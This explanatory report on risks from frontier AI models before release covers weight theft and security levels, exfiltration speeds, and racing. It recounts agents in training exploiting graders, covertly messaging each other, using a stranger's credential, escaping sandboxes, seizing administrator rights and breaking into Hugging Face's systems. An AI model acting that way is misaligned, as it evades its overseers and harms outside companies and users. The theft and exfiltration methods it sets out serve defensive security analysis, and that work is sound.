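# Threats to check when training a frontier model before release: weight theft, unintended escape, and racing induced by training plans

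## Why a model can be dangerous before it is released

A frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, can cause harm before it is released. The small number of companies that train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually have a working version months before the public can use it. During that time, a thief can copy the model, or the model can act, while in use inside the company, on computers or people that its developer meant to keep out of its reach. Even before the model exists, news that a company plans a large training run may lead its rivals to hurry. Much of the industry's safety practice, however, grew up around the release decision, in which a company tests its model and then decides whether customers may have it.

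### The life of a model before release

A model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers adjusted during training, and a fairly small program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or alter it, for instance by training away its refusals of harmful requests. The research organisation RAND focused a study of AI security on the weights because they are the product of a developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and because they would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with developing them. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the security researcher Sella Nevo cites an estimate of $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025),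 a commentary on unreleased models, puts frontier training runs at close to $1 billion.

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training in case hardware fails or a change goes wrong. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so there are weights worth stealing well before training ends, often in more than one place.

A run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of stored text, code or other data. At this stage, the engineers who operate the computing cluster, the software that runs the job, and anyone who has broken into the engineers' accounts or that software can access the weights. The model itself can reach very little. It receives data and produces a prediction, which a program compares with what came next. It has no tools, and the only people it could persuade are engineers who sample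 a checkpoint to see how training is going. These limits are a fair reason to think escape unlikely during pretraining, but they don't prevent theft. Escape may not remain unlikely in later stages, because a model may learn a good deal about computer security from stored text and need only modest further training to use that knowledge.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and a program, a person or another model scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task might be to repair a fault in a program or find a fact on the web, so the model needs tools such as a command line or a browser. The tasks, the tools and the computers they run on make up the training environment. Developers normally place it in a sandbox, an isolated system meant to limit what the model can reach. The isolation is rarely complete,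 because many tasks need some outside access, such as to download software, and people can make mistakes when they configure the sandbox. During training, the model can therefore act on everything inside its environment and on anything outside it that the sandbox leaves open.

More people and systems touch the model during RL, too. People write the tasks, people or software grade the answers, and developers may buy in both kinds of work. Outsiders can also tamper with the training data. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated the output of a model trained to follow instructions by planting as few as 100 examples. If a shortcut earns a high score because the grader misses it, training makes the model more likely to take that shortcut again. The same commentary notes that OpenAI's o1 exploited bugs in ways its makers had not anticipated, and that Anthropic's Claude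 had followed the letter of its tasks while subverting their purpose.

Capability tests measure what the model can do, especially what could be dangerous. Company staff run most of them, and outside evaluators sometimes run others, usually without holding the weights. A serious test gives the model good tools and a hard problem, and may use a version without the refusals built into the released model. This makes the test more informative but also riskier, because a model being tested on breaking into computers has both the means and the instruction to try. Agents got out of test environments in several incidents in 2026.

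Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before public release or without it. According to AI Frontiers, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were each deployed internally for months, and companies have more reason to prolong this period as models get better at research, since they gain little by selling rivals a tool that speeds up their own work. A model has its widest reach during internal deployment, when it may read and change the company's code, work on the training infrastructure and help to produce its successor. A compromised or misbehaving system with this access could take over computing resources, copy itself to outside servers, or plant subtle biases in later models, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier*. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) asks developers to install tools that detect internal agents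 misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

Training, testing and internal use overlap in practice. Staff may use a checkpoint for daily work in the same week that testers examine it, while the run that produced it continues. A company that expects internal use to start after testing may already be using the model.

An escape occurs when a model acts on systems or people outside the limits set for it, whether or not its weights leave the developer's control. Self-exfiltration is the narrower case in which a model copies its own weights out of that control. An agent that leaves its sandbox and breaks into another company's server has escaped, but it still runs on its developer's hardware, so the developer can stop it by shutting down the process. The developer cannot stop a self-exfiltrated copy this way. Self-exfiltration is also harder, because the model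 must move a very large file unnoticed and then find hardware able to run it. Evidence of escape should therefore not automatically count as evidence of self-exfiltration.

### METR's argument against waiting for release

A powerful model can endanger people who never use it, while it is still inside the company that built it. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, made this general argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The paper contrasts models with products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer, so crash tests and checks for choking hazards are early enough if companies do them before sale.

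METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before release. Thieves could steal the weights, or the secret methods needed to build a similar model. Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons while no one outside the company knows it exists. The model could also pursue goals its developer never intended. During training or internal use, it might sabotage research, move its weights off company hardware, or gather human supporters by persuasion or coercion. In each case, a test just before release may come after the harm has already happened.

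METR notes in a footnote that the risk of theft remains even after a company stops using a model. Most risky uses of a model stop being a risk when the use stops. If a company withdraws a model from customers, they can no longer misuse it, and if staff stop using it, internal misuse ends too. But once the weights exist, a thief may take them even if nobody ever runs the model again. A company that trains a model, finds it too dangerous to release and shelves it therefore still faces the full risk of theft. To remove that risk, it would have to delete every copy of the weights, including old checkpoints.

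In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that undeployed systems are tempting targets for theft, and that loss of control can also happen before deployment.

Because these risks arise before release, METR wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wants them to secure the weights they have before building more powerful models, monitor what staff and agents do with unreleased models, publish their policies on all of this, and protect whistleblowers. METR compares this to research on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strong security long before anyone proposes to use the product.

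METR wants developers to keep testing models before release. It calls this testing likely necessary, and the testing can prevent outsiders from using a public model for cybercrime. METR somewhat overstates how much company policies focus on release, since its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that also provide for tests during training and after deployment. Its complaint is therefore about emphasis. The argument is also stronger on theft than on misbehaviour, because theft requires only a valuable file and a capable thief, whereas misbehaviour requires a model with both the ability and some tendency to act against its developer. In January 2025 METR offered such misbehaviour as a possibility without reporting a case. METR also objects to companies developing models unannounced, yet grants that keeping a model's existence quiet gives some protection against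 thieves.

### Four threats and where they arise

Four threats can arise before a model is released, and each deserves separate treatment. The first is theft of the weights by attackers, who range from lone hackers to states. The second is escape through software or people, in which the model gets past its limits through the computers it works on or by influencing someone who reads its outputs and can act on its behalf. The third is escape by a route that nobody foresaw, which developers therefore cannot close or test in advance. The fourth is racing, in which developers rush their work or take less care because they fear that a rival will get there first. News of a training plan may start or worsen such a race.

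| Stage | Theft of weights | Escape through software or people | Escape by an unforeseen route | Racing caused by the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | No weights yet | No | No | Can begin here |
| Pretraining | Yes, from the first useful checkpoint | Slight | Slight | Yes |
| RL with tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if results or rumours spread |
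| Internal deployment | Yes | Yes, with the widest reach | Yes | Yes, if results or rumours spread |
| Storage, model unused | Yes | No, while nothing runs it | No, while nothing runs it | Little |

The entries are judgements about a typical run, and a particular company's run may differ. For example, if a company connected a model to tools during what it called pretraining, the "slight" rating in that row would no longer hold. Unlike weight theft and escape, racing can begin before a model exists. Rivals respond to what they believe about a company's plan, so a budget, an order for chips or a leak can set off racing, which can persist even if the company later abandons the run.

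### The debate of 2023

METR's argument had a precedent in the scaling policies that AI companies began to publish in the autumn of 2023. These policies state how capable a model the company is ready to handle and what it will do if a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. Anthropic (2023) issued its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September and divided catastrophic risks into deployment risks and containment risks. Deployment risks come from active use of a model, including misuse by the company's own staff. Containment risks "arise from merely possessing a powerful AI model", and the policy's examples were a model that a thief could use to produce weapons of mass destruction and a model that escapes on its own during internal use.

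Deployment measures would determine when Anthropic could deploy a model, and containment measures would determine when it could start or continue training one. The company promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outgrew the containment measures in place, though it did not think possessing the models of that time posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeated the commitment in published remarks at the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. He said that if a model had dangerous capabilities, the company would not deploy it or train more powerful ones until safeguards were ready.

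METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, when METR was still called ARC Evals. It concluded that if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer needs strong security against theft before it is safe to build the model at all. For models able to acquire resources and copy themselves, it asked for security against exfiltration by malicious actors and possibly by the model itself. That October, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of such policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that developers lacked the security or internal controls "to even safely train" very powerful models. He still thought the current risk was low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to danger.

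OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, sorted models by level of risk, the highest being Critical. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it would let a model reach Critical during training as long as safeguards brought the remaining risk back down. He argued that training should stop before that level because nobody knew that the training process itself was safe. In his view, a model with Critical powers of persuasion would not be safe for people to read, and one with Critical skill at hacking or acting alone should not be connected to anything. Even with the model disconnected, he warned, its developer should beware "unimagined physical affordances", meaning ways of acting on the world that nobody had pictured, including some that might restore the connection. He also wanted OpenAI to put more weight on protecting a model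 from theft.

In 2023, METR raised the problem of racing by asking what would happen if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's post *RSPs are pauses done right* asked for scaling policies to include some way of handling race dynamics, and Christiano warned that a pause in the West alone could drive development into jurisdictions with laxer rules. This worry later changed Anthropic's policy, a later version of which argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI regretted the loss of the commitment to pause, though it viewed the new policy as a whole more favourably.

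In all of these texts, the problem starts when one developer holds back, whereas racing caused by a training plan starts when one developer goes ahead and the news hurries the others. Zvi came close to this when he proposed that OpenAI track competitive pressure, but he described pressure on people to hand decisions over to AI systems. His post is the closest match found so far, since it covers theft, danger to readers and unimagined routes. No text has been found that connects those three to racing caused by the plan, and the participants in the 2023 debate seem to have raised the threats separately.

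## Theft of the model's weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without most of the controls around it. Many of those controls are programs or people that work on the developer's own systems, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, logs of what each customer asks, and staff who close accounts. For example, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company document of the same name, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public behind broader classifiers and keeps Mythos 5 for invited organisations. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

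### What a thief gains

Running a stolen model costs little compared with making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists two things a thief would still need. One is hardware, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The other is the model's architecture, which is how the program combines the weights, and a thief might work that out from the structure of the stolen file.

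A stolen model would still have its trained refusals, but Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects attackers to train them away so that they can use the model for mass surveillance or weapons work. The short post, which Banerjee says was written hastily, also lists what a thief would not gain. Stolen weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model, unless the training data included the company's internal documents, in which case the thief could question the model about them. A thief would also struggle to make money by selling public access, since a state such as Russia lacks the hardware to match OpenAI's prices. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, though Banerjee doubts that the weights would be worth that much.

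Theft could also end a developer's advantage from holding a model that nobody else has. Banerjee imagines a company whose unreleased model speeds up its AI research fivefold. A rival state that stole the model could use it in its own laboratories and might overtake the company. No model is known to speed up research that much, but developers do hold back their strongest models. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had a stronger model that it did not currently plan to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

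An outsider can also copy some of a model's abilities without touching the weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. A model in public use is exposed to this, but an unreleased model is exposed only through the staff, contractors and testers who can obtain its answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company counts such an attack as successful if the attacker gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the resulting model really improves at coding, cyber-offence or biology.

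Anthropic defends against distillation by shortening and paraphrasing the reasoning that customers see, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. To measure the effect, the company trained base models on transcripts from its own service. The defence clearly reduced the gains on coding and cyber tasks, but results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic calls the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it. Distillation also produces only an imitation of the model, which the attacker must pay to train. As distillation becomes more expensive, theft becomes more attractive by comparison, which is one reason Anthropic expects attackers to try harder to steal its weights.

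### Classes of attacker and levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, defined by which attackers a system can withstand. The study suggests measures that would probably achieve each level, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

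| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password; access logs; commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only; tracking of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access; software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them; approval by more than one person |
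| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; encryption of the weights while in use |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers in its row, or most of them, while for SL5 the claim that it can stop them need only be plausible. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. Since then, a task force of around 40 people has begun working to give American developers the option of SL5 by about 2028. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

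The study lists 38 methods of attack in nine groups. Four groups are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system, for example through a less well-guarded copy. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation and exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The other four are: eavesdropping on equipment or reaching networks with no outside connection; entering the building by stealth or force; compromising a supplier; and bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods successfully against other kinds of real targets.

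This variety matters because strong protection against one route does nothing to block another. A company can encrypt every official copy and still have the model stolen from a forgotten one. The experts also scored how feasible each method is for each class of attacker, and found eight that are probably beyond criminals and ordinary insiders but within reach of states. A company that plans only for criminals may never have considered these eight. Each score covers a single operation, so an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 64 percent.

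The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed about details of SL3, but above that they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore reasonable goals for planning, but completing their measures is weak evidence that a company is safe. The study also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. Weights are harder to protect from the developer's own government if it is willing to use force or legal power against the developer.

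### Where developers stood in 2025 and 2026

Securing the weights is a standard part of company policy, and METR found it in the safety policies of twelve developers. How well they do it is harder to establish, and the published estimates come from informed observers, not inspections. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 task force, gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few beginning on SL4 and some much lower. About a year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at SL3 and credited Anthropic with some measures that belong to or approach SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run.

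Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. They want independent auditors to see confidential records and to examine security against model theft, including for models a company uses only internally.

Anthropic has published the most detail about which attackers it does not expect to stop. When it adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, it described the security part as protection against non-state attackers. (ASL is Anthropic's own scale and does not match RAND's numbering.) That May, it also widened the standard's exclusion for insiders from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The standard therefore did not cover theft by the employees best placed to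 copy the weights, because the policy at that time defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

The position was much the same in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic says its security covers criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack with new chains of previously unknown software flaws. It adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers. The report lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys and limits on outgoing data. The public version redacts caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six.

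These exclusions complicate the estimate that developers are at SL3, because RAND's definition of that level includes protection against insiders. A company could have most of the SL3 measures and still lack the protection that level requires.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could substitute for the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself plans at least ASL-3 protection for models that reach the weapons threshold. For models that could automate AI research, it plans ambitious security projects and central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people and models.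 It does not commit to reaching SL4 on its own. When it introduced this third generation of the policy, Anthropic explained that some countermeasures against state-level actors would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to implement.

Even the recommended SL4 may be too low for automated research. Under the policy, a developer should be able to argue that theft will not significantly help even groups backed by top-tier states to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 covers only those states' standard operations. A model that could automate AI research would plausibly be a top-priority target, and SL5 is meant for such targets.

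According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on company safety claims, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy went further, with an ASL-4 standard that was to protect against theft by states. The post finds this hardly credible without a more detailed plan. It also notes that Google DeepMind's planning stopped at SL4 and reserved that level for AI that could fully automate AI research.

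OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties security to capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold needs security controls that meet a High standard during development. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified controls that would meet a Critical standard. These requirements have the advantage of applying before release. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* objects that the framework leaves the extra measures vague, and that some internal models may never undergo the tests that would trigger them. For example, companies keep versions without refusals for safety research, and versions with extra training in a dangerous skill. Theft of these versions may be worse than theft of the released model, so the essay recommends protecting every internal model that is riskier than the released one against standard state operations.

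### What is particular to training

A finished model in public use needs few ways to reach its weights. Customers only send and receive text, so the interface can be limited to returning text and never the weights file. RAND regards such interfaces as one of the main reasons weights are easier to protect than other secrets. Restricting access this way is harder during training, because the training software must change every weight many thousands of times across a large cluster, and engineers keep altering that software during the run. More programs can therefore read the whole model, and more people can change those programs.

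Copies of the weights also accumulate during training. A 90-day run that saved a checkpoint every four hours would produce 540. Most developers would delete many but keep some for comparison and research, and an attacker needs only one copy from late in the run. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, which SL2 already rules out. For this reason, the study recommends bringing all copies into a small number of monitored systems before trying anything more elaborate.

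One of the sharpest disagreements among the experts RAND consulted was over how many people should have access to those systems. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces could ease the conflict, because researchers who can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it pose less of a threat. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that addressing it deserves significant effort.

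An insider may steal the weights because of a grievance, for money or under threat, and a security system can hardly distinguish an insider from an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. Background checks therefore aren't enough on their own. Requiring two people to approve access helps against a single dishonest employee, unless colleagues approve each other's requests out of habit. It helps less against someone senior enough to waive the rule, so Anthropic's recommendations for automated AI research also cover the most privileged engineers and the chief executive.

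Security methods from secret government work would not transfer easily to AI companies. Thiergart pointed out that many of the technical staff at American AI companies are not American citizens, that government security clearances take too long for the industry, and that strict separation of information between teams would slow research too much. This separation would be especially disruptive during a training run, where one engineer may need to understand several parts of the system to find a fault.

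When a developer rents machines from a cloud provider, the provider's technicians are also a potential threat because they control the building and the hardware. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it starts using new computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity. Providers' technicians are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders because they work for another company but may have an insider's access. If a policy covers corporate spies but excludes sophisticated insiders, the developer needs to say whether it covers these technicians.

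Confidential computing partly addresses this. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area of the chip, so someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it directly. The experts strongly agreed that it was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use.

### How long it takes to move a model

A frontier model's weights are so large that they are slow to copy over a network, which gives the defender an advantage that few other secrets offer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

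| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 megabytes a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 56 hours | 231 days |
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 116 days |
| A trillion weights at half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 14 hours | 58 days |
| A smaller model of 100 billion weights at one byte each | 0.1 terabytes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

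A cap on outgoing data therefore slows theft more than it prevents it. An intruder who would otherwise need a single night must stay undetected for months, while the security team looks for unusual traffic, updates software and changes credentials. The cap works even if the defenders don't know how the intruder got in, which makes it useful against states whose methods are unknown. It would also slow a model that tried to copy out its own weights.

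The lowest workable cap depends on what else the machines must send. A token of text is about four bytes, so 100 kilobytes a second is enough for 25,000 tokens a second, or about 500 users receiving 50 tokens a second each. A service with a million simultaneous users at that speed would send 200 megabytes a second. A thief who could use that much capacity could steal a terabyte in under an hour and a half. At that scale, a single cap for the whole service is nearly useless, and the developer has to set limits for each machine or connection.

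A cluster used only for training takes in large amounts of data but, with no customers to serve, should send out little beyond logs and measurements. A low cap on outbound data therefore interferes less with its work than with that of a cluster that serves customers. However, some training runs extend over several sites and must exchange large volumes of data between them, and the developer eventually has to move the finished model to the machines that will serve it. A thief could misuse the fast connections needed for these transfers, so each needs its own approval and monitoring.

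These differences may explain part of what RAND calls a heated debate. Some of its experts considered limits on output incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first view for an isolated training cluster and the second for a busy public service. Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that it does so in the network, whereas SL4 requires a hardware limit. An intruder who takes over the network equipment may be able to lift a limit that exists only there.

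A cap on network traffic doesn't stop a copy that leaves by another route. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, so someone with access to the machines could carry the model out of the building. This is why the higher levels add guards, searches and bans on personal devices. An insider may be able to raise the cap or get a large transfer approved as routine. A thief can also shrink the file before sending it. Storing each weight with less precision can cut the size by half or more, usually with some loss of quality, and a smaller model trained to imitate the large one would transfer even faster. But shrinking the file uses computing power inside the developer's systems, which defenders may notice.

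Bandwidth caps do not protect ideas. Thiergart noted that an important algorithmic secret may be only a few lines of code. Even under a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, a thief could copy out a megabyte of code in ten seconds.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Stolen weights may not stay valuable for long. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If so, a criminal could wait and download a model that is nearly as good, with safeguards that are just as easy to remove. Banerjee gives a short lag as one reason to doubt that stolen weights would fetch a high price. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* goes further and considers the open-weight GLM 5.3 already equal to Mythos 5, but it gives no measurements.

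The objection is largely right for a model that has been on sale for some time, but it is weaker for an unreleased one, because the company could use the model before the public saw it. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in August, the lag is three months from release, but a thief who took the weights in January would have had a seven-month lead. A model that the developer never releases may keep its advantage for just as long, and outsiders would not know what they were trying to match.

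A few months can also matter. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months. It also reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it had fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A thief with a uniquely capable hacking model could do much of the damage before anyone else had a comparable model for defence. A few months' lead matters in research too, because a stolen model could help to build its own successor. Weak security also encourages racing, since a rival that can steal the leader's model can stay close behind.

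The consequences also depend on who steals the model. A state may prefer to keep it secret and use it while the advantage lasts. Criminals or hacktivists might publish it, which would remove the lag for everyone at once and could not be undone. Because of that possibility, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considered SL3 appropriate for the models of the time, even without protection against states.

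Limits on transfer speed are more effective because stolen weights lose value over time. At 100 kilobytes a second, a terabyte takes nearly four months to copy, which is about how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. By then the thief's checkpoint would be four months old, and open-weight developers might have published something similar. At 10 megabytes a second, the copy takes only about a day. A strict cap might therefore remove much of the reward for stealing an unreleased model over the network, but only while open-weight developers keep up. It would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

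### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral that performed close to GPT-4's level. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the second leak in January 2024.

The confirmed or reported losses from the largest closed developers involve secrets other than weights. Thiergart described an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code and, through a separate error, information about its unreleased model Mythos Preview.

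That spring, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key for Anthropic's models, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then allowed only selected organisations to use. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, so they lost the model when the key stopped working. Until then, they could put questions to it and collect the answers, which might have been used for distillation.

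None of these cases involves an intruder stealing a closed frontier model's weights, and no such theft seems to be publicly known. This is modest reassurance at best. Officials told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A company might not know that its weights had been stolen, and a state that had them would have good reason to keep quiet.

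## Agents that leave their training environment

According to an older argument, a model is very unlikely to escape during training. Nearly all the computation goes into pretraining, when the model has no opportunity to act. In later stages the model interacts to some extent with people and software, but its outputs are far too small to carry its weights. Even an escaped copy would need a lot of specialised hardware, which defenders might be able to trace.

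A model could send out its own weights through its outputs only slowly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. If its vocabulary has 65,536 (2^16) tokens, each token can carry at most 16 bits, so writing out the weights would take at least 8 trillion ÷ 16 = 500 billion tokens. One copy of the model producing 50 tokens a second would need about 317 years, and a thousand copies splitting the work without error would need about 116 days. Readable text carries far less than 16 bits a token, so hiding the weights in ordinary answers would take even longer.

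The argument holds for pretraining and for any model that can only return text, but it fails once developers give the model tools. A model with a command line can make another program send a whole file by writing a command of a few dozen tokens. The network and the access controls then limit the transfer. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 one of its agents (a model working on a task with tools) downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account on an outside service. Writing out that file would have taken at least 366 million tokens, so the number of tokens a model writes is a poor guide to how much data it can move. The incident is not evidence that a model could have copied itself out, because the agent was bringing data in and a terabyte of weights is nearly 1,400 times larger than the file.

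The calculation also applies only to self-exfiltration. An agent can break into a company's computers or publish a secret without moving its weights.

### How a narrow goal leads out of the sandbox

A model can break out of its sandbox if it has a scored task, an obstacle that blocks the intended solution, something outside the sandbox that might help, and time to keep trying. It doesn't need to dislike confinement. OpenAI found this sequence repeatedly when it reviewed its training runs in the summer of 2026.

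On 8 May, an agent in one of those runs had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to documents stored online. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to get online through one of the few services it could reach, an internal store of software packages, and failed. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. The next day, another agent in the same training experiment, which had some internet access, used a stranger's exposed credential to look for that file on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened two months before the incident that made the news.

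Training can then reinforce whatever behaviour scores well. In another task, an agent had to change the time shown on a post on a local social media site, which had no setting for this. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time, for which it received a positive score. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the model behind the July incident. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

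Agents often turned to forbidden methods only after working on a task for some time. OpenAI's agents were more likely to use the improvised message board when they had harder tasks and when they reasoned for longer. Developers want models to be persistent enough to finish difficult work, so the problem is hard to train away.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a target program. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block such work in its products. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. OpenAI did not intend to release that model, so a safety check tied to release would not have covered it. The rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6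 Sol, a public model.

OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. Investigators then found the compromise, rebuilt the store and closed the known routes, but incident response leaders did not yet grasp the message board's significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to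 act on.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also misused a user's account at a second company and a customer's workload at a cloud provider.

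Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and was about agents gaining administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they connected the two events. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model. It still had not found everything, and on 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. Further pauses followed later in the year.

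OpenAI reports no effect on customer data and does not describe any copying of weights out of the company. But agents held administrator rights in its research systems on 19 July, so confidence in both points depends on the company's records of what the agents did there.

### What the independent investigators found

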